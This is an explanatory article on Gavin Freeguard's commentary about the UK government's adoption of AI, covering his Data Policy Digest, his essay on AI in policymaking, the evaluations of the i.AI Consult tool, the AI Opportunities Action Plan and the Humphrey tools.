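# Gavin Freeguard on the UK government's adoption of AI

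## Who Freeguard is and how his newsletter began

Gavin Freeguard is a British freelance consultant who works on data policy and digital government. Since April 2023 he has compiled the *Data Policy Digest* (the Digest), a newsletter on UK data and AI policy. Its publisher is Connected by Data, a campaign group that wants communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI. He also writes occasional essays on the British state's use of AI. His commentary began under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and has continued under Keir Starmer's Labour government, which took office in July 2024. Ministers in both have looked to AI to get more out of the public sector for less money.

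Much of their interest has been in generative AI, which produces text, images or other media from a prompt. A familiar example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. An official might use such a system to summarise a report, and a department might use one to build a chatbot that answers questions from the public.

Ministers set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011 as a central unit to redesign public services and move them online. It runs the GOV.UK website and One Login, a single account for signing in to different services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), created in February 2023, leads on AI and digital government. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), launched in late 2023, is an in-house team that builds AI tools for the public sector. GDS and i.AI were part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and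 oversees the civil service, until Labour moved them to DSIT in July 2024.

### A Whitehall watcher

Before working on data policy, Freeguard was deputy director of the Orwell Prize, an award for political writing, and senior editor at the Media Standards Trust, according to the Open Data Institute's profile *Gavin Freeguard*. He then advised the Labour MP Harriet Harman on culture, media and sport. After that he joined the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, where he became programme director for data and digital government. He also led its Whitehall Monitor project, which draws heavily on data the government publishes about itself.

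The Institute for Government's page *Gavin Freeguard* lists a piece he wrote in those years against "Take Out the Trash Day", the habit of publishing many documents at once just as parliament rises for the summer, when nobody has time to scrutinise them. He was still watching for similar releases in December 2023, when he advised Digest readers to keep an eye on GOV.UK in the last days before Christmas.

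In February 2021 he joined the policy team of the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that works on access to data, as a special adviser. He looked after the team from November 2022 while the institute found a new head of policy. He belongs to the network of Public Digital, a consultancy founded by members of the original GDS team. His other clients have included the civic technology charity mySociety, the fact-checkers Full Fact and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. He remains an associate of the Institute for Government and runs its Data Bites evenings, where public servants and others present data projects.

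Freeguard is part of the fairly small community he writes about, and has worked for several of the organisations whose reports he recommends. He is open about this, and calls a number of them "our friends" in the Digest.

His work for Connected by Data began with the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, a Conservative attempt to relax data protection law that ministers presented as simpler regulation for business. Connected by Data held an event on the Bill in parliament in December 2022, covering automated decisions, data at work and data in schools. In his write-up, *ensuring people have a say in future data governance*, Freeguard (2023) reported the group's worry that the Bill would undermine existing safeguards and miss a chance to make data governance more democratic. His job as policy associate was to help coordinate civil society's work on the Bill, according to *Gavin Freeguard*,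 MyData's speaker page for a 2023 conference in Helsinki. On 5 December 2023, he appeared in the same role before the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee for an inquiry into the evidence base that government relies on (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

### The Digest

The first edition came out in April 2023, in the week that MPs debated the principles of the data Bill. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) opens with four other reasons for starting a regular summary: the Online Safety Bill, an expected bill on digital markets, the government's new white paper on AI regulation, and a Commons inquiry into AI governance. Freeguard traced the data Bill's history back to September 2020, through two changes of prime minister, and reported that some people were calling it the Data Protraction Bill. He also told readers that ChatGPT had not written the newsletter.

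The newsletter quickly settled into a regular format. Editions run to several thousand words and cover parliament, the Labour party, other campaigners' reports, jobs, events and things to read. The sections have punning headings, such as "AI got 'rithm" for AI and "DSIT up and take notice" for the department. Much of the text is other people's headlines, each with a link, separated by dots. Freeguard adds his own remarks in brackets or in a half-sentence at the end. In May 2024 he added a contents list to the sixteenth edition.

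This makes the Digest a difficult source for his opinions, because he can link to something without endorsing it and joke about an announcement without making a case against it. The pronouns help a little, since "I" means Freeguard and "we" generally means Connected by Data, whose positions he helped to form but did not decide alone.

Freeguard published ten editions between April and December 2023, with a gap of more than six weeks before the third and a summer break after the fifth. For 2024 he resolved to make the Digest "shorter and more frequent". He published seventeen editions that year, including weekly ones during the general election campaign, with the twentieth on 27 June and the twenty-first on polling day, 4 July. But he opened the twenty-sixth by complaining that it was already too long.

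*Data Policy Digest* stopped because its funding ran out. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, which is separate from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation that published Freeguard's essay on AI and policymaking, had paid for it as part of a grant for Connected by Data's work with civil society groups. In the 28th edition, in January 2025, Freeguard told readers that the latest application to the trust had failed and that this would be the last edition in that form. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2024–25* gives the readership as 740 subscribers and the year's output as 18 editions, which matches the numbering if the count runs from January 2024 to January 2025. According to the same report, grants tied to particular projects supplied £285,000 of the organisation's £446,000 income, which left little to support a newsletter without a grant of its own.

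The 29th edition, headed "Something stirs!", ended the pause. The project page gives no date for it, but it was online by 16 September 2025. It was slimmer than earlier editions and mostly covered the UK parliament and government. The search for lasting funding was still going on.

### AI inside government under the Conservatives

In the Digest's first year, AI in the civil service was a side issue. Edition after edition led with the data Bill, and most of the items on AI concerned regulation or the technology companies. Freeguard's remarks on the government's own use of AI are scattered among this other coverage.

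An early example is in the second edition, of 9 May 2023. The Home Office had planned an AI hackathon, a short event at which programmers build prototypes, to help with its backlog of asylum claims. Freeguard wrote that the department seemed to think the hackathon could be a quick fix, and added the stage direction "stares in tech solutionism". Tech solutionism is the belief that a technical product will solve a problem whose causes aren't technical. He didn't argue the point, but the suspicion behind the jibe is that the department was treating an administrative failure as a shortage of software.

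By the third edition, of 27 June, Sunak had announced an international AI summit for the autumn. Freeguard noted that civil society and the public had been absent from the AI roundtables Downing Street and DSIT were holding with industry, and he hoped the summit would do better. In the same edition he counted 17 uses of "world leading" in the government's new semiconductor strategy and concluded that Britain at least led the world in its number of technology strategies.

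The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Connected by Data campaigned around it as well as covering it. With the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, it coordinated an open letter from more than 100 signatories, who wanted communities, workers and civil society to have a voice. It also organised a People's Panel of 11 members of the public to follow the fringe events. In the ninth edition, of 16 November, Freeguard listed the official results without much argument: the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced models, a plan for testing them, and a new AI Safety Institute. He added "Now let us never speak of it again", then admitted that there would be "AI all day every day until the end of time". His list of pre-summit announcements included, without comment, a Telegraph report that Sunak would launch a chatbot to help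 people pay taxes and access pensions.

He treated the launch of i.AI in much the same spirit. In the tenth edition, of 19 December 2023, he put "launching" in inverted commas because people who followed the subject had known of the team for some time, though details were scarce. The claim that its purpose was to replace civil service jobs came from a Politico headline about the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, and his "hit squad". Freeguard pointed readers to the sign-up page in case they wanted "one of those jobs helping to replace jobs". Nothing in the edition shows whether he thought i.AI was a bad idea.

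The next few editions contain much news about AI in departments and little opinion. In the eleventh, on 19 January 2024, he relayed that 6% of DSIT's officials worked entirely on AI, that GDS was trying out generative AI on GOV.UK, and that a Cabinet Office algorithm was helping to sort and delete files. A Cabinet Office minister, Alex Burghart, had meanwhile talked of using AI in place of civil servants to detect fraud. In the thirteenth, on 21 February, he linked to a report that GOV.UK's chatbot could not go into general use until AI firms dealt with "hallucinations", the false statements that such systems produce with confidence. Beside it he put the news that the Department for Work and Pensions had banned its officials from using ChatGPT. The pairing is pointed, though it is hard to tell whether he meant it to be.

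When he did comment, he returned to trust. The twelfth edition, of 5 February 2024, includes an item on the Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey whose findings that year suggested that rapid innovation could deepen public distrust. He wrote that perhaps the government would now believe "us" when "we say you need to build trust in order to innovate". Connected by Data shares this position. The group had complained in April 2023 that the AI white paper gave only lip service to the public's voice, and it repeated the complaint in February 2024, when ministers published their response to the consultation.

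In February 2024 the government appointed Craig Suckling, from Amazon Web Services, as chief data officer. Freeguard's account of how long this took is his most characteristic passage of the period, though it hardly mentions AI. The previous holder, the former GDS head Mike Bracken, took the title in 2015 and left within months. A 2017 strategy promised a successor by 2020. A 2020 strategy repeated the promise, but somebody later quietly altered the details. Recruitment rounds followed in 2022 and 2023. "Let's hope it doesn't take them quite as long to actually get anything done," he ended. The nine-year delay is a matter of public record, and it gives people some reason to doubt the government's timetable for AI.

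### The change of government

After winning the election on 4 July 2024, Labour almost immediately moved GDS, i.AI and the Central Digital and Data Office, which set digital strategy for departments, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. The department was to become the "digital centre" of government. The 22nd edition, of 19 July, contains Freeguard's fullest analysis from these two years, in a single paragraph. He thought DSIT, a newish department outside the traditional centre of Downing Street, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, might lack "the controls and clout" to make other departments act. He added that even a sensible reorganisation causes disruption at first. He had written much the same about the creation of DSIT in the first edition, noting that it took a month just to complete the list of ministers.

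He also saw reasons for the move to succeed. It could bring the public sector's own data work closer to policy on data outside it. The new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was an ally of the prime minister, and ministers seemed to have a clear purpose in serving citizens better. Freeguard took "some encouragement" from Labour's decision to drop the worst parts of the old data Bill, and hoped it meant that the government would listen to more than "a small slice of industry".

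The same edition shows that he thought the pressure was coming from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, which had just published several papers on the gains AI could bring to the state. Freeguard noted the backlash after it emerged that the institute had used AI to produce some of that research, and added a pun, "You can't write Bl_AI_r without AI". In the 24th edition, of 2 September, he linked to a Politico article on Blair's "AI mania" under the heading "Automation, automation, automation", a play on Blair's old slogan about education.

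By then Kyle's department, DSIT, had asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to draw up what became the AI Opportunities Action Plan. This was the first test of Freeguard's hope that the government would listen to a wider range of people. DSIT's social media posts suggested that it was consulting some people outside government but leaving out parts of civil society, which Freeguard reported had "led to quite the debate". He gave readers the address for sending in their views and told them to hurry. He also said that Connected by Data hoped to bring Clifford to a meeting of its civil society network, and according to the group's annual report, Clifford attended.

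## His essay on whether AI can improve policymaking

Freeguard set out his thinking more fully in *Definitions, digital, and distance*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity that works on poverty, which had asked seven experts to what extent AI could improve public policymaking. The essay is undated, but he mentions GDS's move to DSIT in a footnote, so he can't have finished it before July 2024. Public Digital recommended it in a round-up that also linked to reactions to the move, which suggests it came out that summer. Another contributor, Parker, wrote in *Harder, better, faster, stronger* that Oliver Dowden had made a remark as deputy prime minister "earlier this year", which also fits the second half of 2024. By February 2025, Ibison was quoting Freeguard's conclusion in *An update on AI at JRF*. Freeguard therefore almost certainly wrote the essay before the AI Opportunities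 Action Plan, and before i.AI had published any evaluation of the tool he discusses most.

### The order of the questions

Freeguard begins by looking for a definition of "policy" on GOV.UK. He finds standards, specialisms and a career model, but has to go back to a 2012 GDS blog post for a usable definition: "statements of the government's position, intent or action". He enjoys the irony, because GDS then defined itself against policy and wanted to put delivery first. He argues that nobody can tell whether AI would improve policymaking without knowing what policymaking is and where it goes wrong, so he wants to start with those questions.

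Freeguard lists many faults that he says people in and around policymaking are likely to mention. Policymaking has hardly changed in decades, and outsiders can't see how it works. Officials rely on the evidence and stakeholders they can reach most easily. Policy staff work apart from the people who deliver services, departments struggle to share data, and few officials learn whether an earlier policy worked. Elections encourage short-term thinking, new ministers bring new priorities, and officials sometimes look for evidence to fit decisions ministers have already made. People also rush to answers before they understand the problem, and asking about AI first would be an example.

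He doesn't rank these complaints or say how common each one is. Software might help with scattered data or forgotten evaluations, but it can do very little about ministerial turnover.

Freeguard's definition of AI includes the older methods of automation and data analysis that government has used for years, as well as generative AI. He answers the question with pairs of possible outcomes, one good and one bad. AI could let officials use more data more quickly, or it could favour whatever is easiest to measure, strip out the context and embed old biases. It could make decisions more transparent by keeping a digital record of how officials reached them, or more opaque if part of the work goes to an algorithm that nobody can inspect. It could help to summarise submissions and suggest ideas, or it could generate gibberish and fail to make up for the poor state of the government's own knowledge.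 Freeguard doesn't say how likely each outcome is, and pairs like these are hard to prove wrong, so they are more useful as questions to ask about a particular system than as predictions.

### Tax discs and transformation

Freeguard draws his main analogy from the early years of GDS. Digitisation puts an existing process online, such as by turning a paper form into a web form, while transformation redesigns the whole service around its users and the problem they have. His example is the vehicle tax disc, which British drivers used to display on the windscreen to show that they had paid. A government could digitise the disc by letting drivers order it online, or it could stop issuing discs and use cameras to check number plates against a register of vehicles. Freeguard suggests that the state could likewise link its data to work out what benefits someone is due and award them automatically.

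He sees value in digitisation. A shorter, less intimidating form can matter a great deal to somebody claiming benefits, and even that is seldom simple to produce. The equivalent in policymaking would be adding AI to the existing stages, but officials could instead ask whether it makes a fundamentally different process possible. His concern with the second approach is that existing data, assumptions and power relationships shape many AI systems, so a process built on those systems may reproduce the past it was meant to replace.

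He also takes two lessons from the GDS period. The first is to ask whether digital transformation delivered its supporters' more ambitious claims before believing similar claims about AI. He doesn't answer this question, which is a pity, because the answer would help readers judge how far to discount the current promises. The second is to judge any AI reform by its effectiveness and public good as well as its efficiency. Supporters of digital transformation also claimed more than savings, including better experiences for citizens.

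### Distance, and the cost of reading consultations

Freeguard sees distance as a common theme in many of the faults he lists. He means the gaps between policy staff and delivery staff, between one department's data and another's, between today's officials and the lessons of the past, and between bureaucrats and the effects of their decisions. AI could narrow some of these gaps by helping officials analyse and share information. But he thinks the key distance may be the one between the state and the public.

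Government often tries to bridge that gap with a public consultation, publishing questions and inviting written answers. i.AI had built a tool called Consult to sort the answers into themes, and the government later included it in Humphrey, the set of AI tools for civil servants that it launched in January 2025. Freeguard quotes i.AI's estimate that 30,000 responses take about 25 analysts three months to analyse and write up, which works out at around 20 responses per analyst per working day. He thought automating this work "could be a big win".

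The estimate comes from i.AI's early description of the project, preserved in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)*, which also put the cost of consultations at about £80 million a year. By May 2025 the official figure was much lower. In the UK government's *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, ministers cited £20 million in staff costs for 75,000 days of analysis across 500 consultations. That averages 150 days per consultation, about a tenth of the roughly 1,500 working days in Freeguard's example, so only unusually large consultations could produce savings on that scale.

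He worried that people who know AI will analyse their responses may write differently, and that some may try to game Consult so that their points rise to the top, much as website owners tailor their pages to search engines. He also asked whether the tool is, in his terms, digitisation rather than transformation, merely upgrading the existing consultation process when the government should be rethinking it altogether.

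### How well Consult works

Consult uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read the answers to each question and propose a list of themes. Policy staff edit and approve the list. The model then assigns each answer to any themes that fit, and officials see the totals on a dashboard.

i.AI's evaluations mostly test the assigning, with a score called F1 that runs from 0 to 1. It combines recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found) with precision (the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted):

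F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision)

If a reviewer chooses themes A and C and Consult finds only A, recall is one half, precision is 1, and F1 is two thirds. i.AI averages these scores over all the answers.

Consult's first live trial was on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how six officials divided the answers between them and corrected Consult's labels. They left Consult's labels unchanged on 60% of the answers. The corrections generally moved a theme less than one place in the ranking by frequency, though a few themes moved four or five. Consult was bad at detecting that a theme was missing. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. Many of the missing themes had been on Consult's original, longer list. The officials found approving the themes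 so laborious that Makinson and colleagues concluded the process would not scale well.

A much larger trial followed, using answers about the Department for Work and Pensions' plans to reform disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers. Pairs of reviewers checked 17,000 of them to measure how far people agree with each other, and single reviewers checked the rest. The single reviewers changed nothing in 73% of cases. They chose "None of the above" for only 4.5%, so the list of themes had few obvious gaps. Consult scored 0.819 on answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 on answers from people who didn't. The similar scores give some reassurance about the biases Freeguard mentions, though only for this one characteristic.

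The third set of results comes from the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water industry regulation in England and Wales. Ministers reported in the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* that Consult had sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts had needed 22 hours to check the results.

| Consultation | Consult against reviewers (F1) | Reviewers against each other (F1) |
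| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier test |
| Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses: paired review | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses: single review | 0.86 | not measured |

Most of these scores are good, but they don't quite show that Consult is as accurate as a person. In the Scottish and benefits trials, reviewers saw Consult's labels before deciding whether to change them, and a tired official may accept a label she wouldn't have chosen herself. In the benefits trial, the 0.816 and the 0.710 also come from different batches of answers, and policy staff gave feedback on the themes between the two batches.

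DSIT's *Consult*, the department's official record of the tool, describes an earlier, smaller test in which people did their own labelling. Two policy advisers each labelled 600 answers, and a senior colleague decided which labels were right. Consult matched the colleague's labels 62% of the time, and the advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. i.AI has changed the tool since then. The Department for Transport tested a similar tool of its own both with reviewers who could see the AI's labels and with a blind comparison, and i.AI could usefully do the same.

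The time saved depends on how much checking officials still do. In the early test, manual labelling took six hours, or roughly 36 seconds an answer if that was one person's time. Reviewers in the later trials took a median of 23 and 19 seconds to check Consult's work. The comparison is rough because the consultations were different, but it suggests that checking every answer would cancel much of the time saved. The Scottish officials wanted to stop checking every answer, though they were nervous about using the tool with no human checks. In May 2025 the UK government said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing each response.

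Both halves of Freeguard's pair on transparency apply to Consult. i.AI has published the tool's code, and the model outputs a reason for each label. But DSIT concedes that the model's decision-making is opaque and that its conclusions are difficult to explain.

### Gaming the tool, or replacing the process

None of these trials included anyone trying to game Consult. DSIT reports that spelling and grammar mistakes don't disrupt the list of themes, but that tests the effect of careless writing rather than deliberate manipulation. Because the code is public, a campaign group could in principle run draft responses through it before submitting them.

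A cruder method is to send many responses, which also works on human analysts if they rank themes by how often they appear. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, 48,345 of them through four organised campaigns. Its staff still decided how much weight to give the campaigns. They merged campaign answers with the others where the questions matched, and considered two campaigns, with 4,146 responses in all, separately. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities.

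In the benefits trial, Consult's first scores were below 0.5 on answers that came through a campaign website, and the reviewers hardly agreed with each other either, perhaps because the questions were very open. Consult then scored 0.86 in the single review, a jump that the Incubator for AI doesn't explain. Where people disagree this much about what a response means, they would probably also struggle to show that someone had manipulated the tool.

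No score could settle Freeguard's other doubt, because all the evaluations measure AI against officials doing the existing job. DSIT even suggests that cheaper analysis might allow more consultations, the very process he wants the government to rethink. A reasonable reply to him is that consultations are harder to drop than the tax disc, whose single function a database took over. They have several functions, and DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about making sure that officials properly read and consider every response. While the government keeps written consultations, faster sorting is worth having, and some of the Scottish officials said that it let them get to the policy questions sooner. But i.AI's researchers interviewed only officials, and didn't ask the people who had responded whether they felt any closer to the government.

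Freeguard's own suggestions begin with a 2016 report on consultations that GDS commissioned. It described digital techniques that go beyond the usual survey, such as asking people for ideas or having them deliberate together. He highlights pol.is, an online tool where participants vote on short statements written by others. It uses machine learning to identify what different groups think and where they agree. Taiwan made it part of a consultation process that also has offline stages, and Policy Lab has used it inside the British government. Pol.is shows participants each other's views, which they never have to consider in an ordinary consultation.

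He also wants "analogue tools". The London Borough of Camden wrote its Data Charter with residents, who met in person on panels, and Connected by Data held its People's Panel on AI around the Bletchley summit. He writes that "distance is diminished through dialogue". He gives each example only a sentence or so, and doesn't say whether any of them changed a decision or how they would work with 50,000 people. He also works with Connected by Data, which ran the People's Panel. i.AI has published far more evidence for Consult than he offers for the alternatives.

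He concludes that AI may have its uses in policymaking "as part of a toolkit of approaches", and that government should welcome pilots, provided it starts from what good policymaking looks like. He thinks many of policymaking's flaws are human and expects the solutions to be human too. The Incubator for AI (i.AI) has been fairly cautious with its pilots. In September 2026, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, it was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations, could not take on new ones, and planned a wider rollout in 2027.

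## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Humphrey tools

In January 2025, Consult became part of a much larger programme. On 13 January, ministers published the AI Opportunities Action Plan (the Plan), 50 recommendations that Peter Kyle had commissioned from Matt Clifford the previous summer. Eight days later, the government announced Humphrey and published an estimate that better use of digital technology could be worth £45 billion a year to the public sector.

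### Scan, pilot, scale

Much of the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) concerns the wider economy, including data centres, skills, copyright and public investment in British AI companies. Clifford devoted twelve recommendations to government's own use of AI, under the slogan "Scan > Pilot > Scale". He thought that the public sector already had some good examples of AI use, but that most were small and isolated.

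Scanning meant appointing an AI lead for each of Labour's five "missions", its long-term goals such as economic growth, and having technical staff match AI's capabilities to the problems where it might help most. For pilots, Clifford wanted teams to build prototypes quickly or buy them through light-touch procurement. Small sums would be easy to obtain, with more controls as spending rose. Teams would evaluate the pilots robustly and publish the results. A central service with its own funding would then spread a few proven tools across the public sector, in some cases nationally. He also proposed building shared AI infrastructure for tens or hundreds of millions of interactions with citizens, and paying specialists at least 75% of the private-sector rate. DSIT's role was to help other bodies "move fast and learn things", an adaptation of Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things".

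In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), ministers agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations. They partly agreed to two, on a licensed collection of British media for training AI and on visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. For the remaining one, on copyright, they referred to a consultation. They said they intended to accept the recommendations on adoption in full.

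Their detailed answers are more cautious. Clifford asked for a scaling service, and DSIT agreed to "scope the development" of one. He wanted to make reusable code and compatible systems mandatory, and DSIT promised them "whenever appropriate". He also wanted the AI leads to consider users' needs "from the outset", which is close to the principle behind Freeguard's distinction between digitisation and transformation. DSIT agreed to appoint the leads but didn't repeat that condition. The omission may mean little, since the answers are only a sentence or two long.

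DSIT also chose five "quick wins" for summer 2025. It would expand one or two existing pilots and a tool for the public, appoint the AI leads, try out an online "AI Knowledge Hub" for sharing guidance and results, and run hackathons to involve startups. Freeguard had mocked a hackathon at the Home Office two years earlier.

None of the 50 recommendations would give the public a say in whether or how government uses AI. Clifford discusses public trust, but mainly as something to secure through regulation, testing and careful handling of data.

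### The five tools

Humphrey is a brand for several separate tools, named after Sir Humphrey Appleby, the wily senior official in the BBC comedy *Yes Minister*. When the UK government announced the package, it said that all civil servants would get it soon and that some of it was ready to use. The tools were at different stages at the time.

Consult was still being tested on responses to past consultations. Departments sometimes paid consultants around £100,000 a time for this work, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT previews 'Humphrey' AI package for civil servants in £45bn productivity drive*.

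Parlex searches decades of Commons and Lords debates. Ministers hoped it would help officials develop policy and steer bills through parliament. Minute transcribes meetings and summarises them in whatever format officials need. Think Digital Partners' *Government to overhaul public sector tech usage* (2025) reports that several central departments were already using Minute in meetings with ministers, and that councils were trying it out. Lex is a tool for legal analysis.

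Redbox was the most general of the five, a chatbot for everyday work such as summarising policy or preparing a briefing. Officials could give it documents classified up to "Official-Sensitive" and choose which language model would answer, according to DSIT's *Redbox*. DSIT has since stopped developing it. The UK government announced this in the same press release as Consult's results for the Independent Water Commission, after noting how much time officials had saved in a trial of Microsoft Copilot, a commercial assistant. The government published Redbox's code, and the engineers moved to other Humphrey tools and more specialised projects.

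The tools run on large language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. i.AI builds the software around the models, including the screens officials use and the instructions the models receive. It can publish that software, as it has with Consult and Redbox, but outsiders can't inspect the companies' leading models in the same way. Freeguard's worry about handing part of a decision to an algorithm nobody can examine therefore applies to the tools as a whole, though it matters far less for meeting notes than for policy advice. Being able to switch models makes the government less dependent on any one company, but it still depends on very few of them.

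### Where the £45 billion comes from

The largest official promise comes from the UK government's *State of digital government review*, which put the unrealised savings and productivity benefits of digital technology in general at over £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public sector spending. The Stack's *HMG sees £45 billion jackpot if it gets it right* attributes the review to the consultancy Bain & Co, which drew on more than 500 leaders in 120 organisations. The review also criticised how much the public sector spends on contractors and consultants.

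A peer asked how the government had arrived at the £45 billion figure. In its answer of 1 April 2025, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), DSIT described a "bottom-up" analysis in which automating routine tasks accounts for £36 billion. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* attributes another £4 billion to moving services to cheaper online channels and £6 billion to reducing fraud and error. These rounded figures add up to £46 billion, nearly four fifths of which depends on automation.

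GDS has published more detail for one such estimate in the UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework*. It values AI and automation outside the civil service at £23.7 billion: £13.6 billion in health from automating 25% of tasks, £7.5 billion in education from automating about a third, and £2.6 billion in the police from automating 29%. If the benefit rises in proportion to the share of tasks, each percentage point in health is worth about £540 million, so a modest error in the assumed share would change the estimate by billions. The £23.7 billion can't simply be added to the £45 billion, because both include tasks automated in the public sector.

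Much of this benefit would be time saved, which doesn't automatically save money. A nurse who spends less time on notes may see more patients, but the hospital's wage bill stays the same. The peer had also asked how much of the £45 billion departments could take as cash, how it was divided between them and how much they would need to invest. When asked for the same breakdown in April 2025, DSIT referred back to the published review, according to Parallel Parliament.

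The Treasury was cautious too. When asked why the June 2025 Spending Review had left out the £45 billion, the Treasury's chief secretary, Darren Jones, said the figure was a long-term estimate of potential benefits (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, had told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in March that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess", Computer Weekly reported. By June 2026 the committee was calling the figure "minister-led hype", according to WireByte's *UK Parliament Committee Criticizes Government's £45 Billion Digital Savings Claims* (2026). It warned that excessive optimism could undermine real efforts to make the public sector more efficient.

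### What Freeguard wrote

The Digest paused at about the time the Plan appeared. The 28th edition, the last before the break, is dated only by its New Year greeting, so the pause may have begun just before or just after the Plan. The 29th was still the latest edition in January 2026. No Digest therefore appeared through the spring and early summer, when DSIT was starting work on the Plan and parliament was asking about the £45 billion.

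The introductions to the 28th and 29th editions don't mention the Plan or Humphrey. In the 28th, Freeguard hoped readers had enjoyed a Christmas break from data and AI, apart from "Wallace and Gromit's terrific take on technology", a reference to a new film in which a robot garden gnome turns to crime. In the 29th, he wrote that a great deal had been going on in parliament and government. Both introductions are only a few sentences long, so the omission doesn't show what he thought of the Plan or that he had nothing to say about it.

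Nothing on Connected by Data's blog adds to this argument and is clearly by Freeguard. *Public sector*, which collects the group's work on AI in government, credits a post about adoption to its founder, Jeni Tennison, but none to Freeguard. *Behind the scenes*, a page of the blog's index, doesn't credit him either, though most posts there appear without an author. His fullest argument about any Humphrey tool is still the discussion of Consult in his essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, which he wrote before the package had a name. Any comparison of his views with the Plan has to rely mainly on objections he made before Clifford published it.

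The Digest may also need a new publisher. Macaulay (2026) wrote in *Weeknotes* in August that Connected by Data was approaching the last six months of its planned five-year life, and that its staff were discussing whether it might continue in another form.

### The case for moving quickly

Clifford called his argument an "asymmetric bet", in which doing too little was much riskier than doing too much. If progress in AI slowed, Britain would still benefit from using the systems it already had, but if progress continued, a country that had held back would lose influence over how the technology developed. He also expected AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves, to arrive very soon. They were in wide use by the end of 2026, which supports his case for preparing early.

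Waiting also hurts the public, even if delays attract less attention than a chatbot's mistakes. The UK government reported in its digital review that HMRC, the tax authority, handles about 100,000 calls a day, the vehicle licensing agency processes about 45,000 letters, and the environment department still runs more than 500 services on paper forms. The Tony Blair Institute estimated in July 2024 that AI could save about a fifth of public servants' working time, though it had used AI to help judge which tasks AI could do. Ministers could use the time saved to improve services or to employ fewer people.

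Advocates can also reply that pilots produce evidence an essay cannot. i.AI ran Consult on a real consultation and found that the tool was bad at noticing missing themes. Freeguard does not dispute this point, since he welcomed pilots himself. Clifford's proposals to publish evaluations and put design specialists on pilot teams would also address some of Freeguard's concerns, if departments follow them.

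Freeguard complained that policy staff work apart from the people who deliver services, and the government's digital review makes the same complaint. It cites the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens applied to stay in Britain after Brexit, as a counterexample. The Home Office worked with the tax and benefits departments to automate checks of residence for more than 6 million people. This resembles Freeguard's idea of awarding benefits automatically. The review credits the scheme's success to collaboration between digital, policy and operational teams, without mentioning AI.

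Freeguard wants officials to establish what is going wrong before they consider AI, whereas the Plan's AI leads have the job of finding places where AI could be a solution, and they will probably find some. The £45 billion figure has a similar bias, because most of it comes from doing routine tasks with less labour, while a redesigned service might not need those tasks at all, as happened with the tax disc.

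Freeguard left open whether digital transformation had delivered what its supporters promised. The calls, letters and paper forms described in the review survived more than a decade of GDS, which is some evidence that it had not. Supporters can fairly say that this shows how much there is still to gain. But AI tools have to work with many of the same old systems, so there is good reason to doubt the timetable, even if the direction is right.

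The asymmetric bet is strongest for tools such as Minute and Parlex, whose mistakes an official can usually spot and correct. It is weaker where a mistake harms someone with little power to challenge it. The Post Office used faulty figures from its Horizon accounting software to prosecute hundreds of sub-postmasters, and compensation years later did not undo the damage. Clifford accepted that departments should adapt AI to each setting, but his procurement model adds controls as spending grows. A cheap pilot can still affect somebody's benefits or immigration status. Linking the controls to possible harm as well as cost would fix this without slowing low-risk projects.

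The advocates offer least on Freeguard's main concern, the distance between the state and the public. They could answer that people would rather get a quick reply from the tax office than sit on a panel about AI, and many probably would. But officials won't learn from faster replies which uses of AI the public would refuse.

### What the government delivered

In January 2026 ministers said in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) that they had met "our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". Several of those commitments were to scope or explore what Clifford had asked the government to do, so meeting a commitment did not always mean completing the action. Ministers also said they had laid the foundations to "begin properly scaling products across 2026 and beyond", but they gave no total for the money saved.

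The largest result they reported for public services is in health, where AI now assists with a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, through the AI Diagnostic Fund. The Plan did not start the fund, which was already running when Clifford cited it as an example of how to scale up, but the fund's growth is good evidence for his view that proven tools can spread.

Other projects were at an earlier stage. i.AI had developed Extract, which turns planning documents into data, and ministers expected to offer it to every council by spring 2026. They had also invited bids for a tool intended to halve the time councils take to decide the simplest planning applications. Regional trials were due by May 2026 and a national rollout in 2027. Ministers were also preparing school trials of AI tutors, which they said could eventually help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils. The update contains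 no evidence yet that councils decided applications faster or that pupils learned more.

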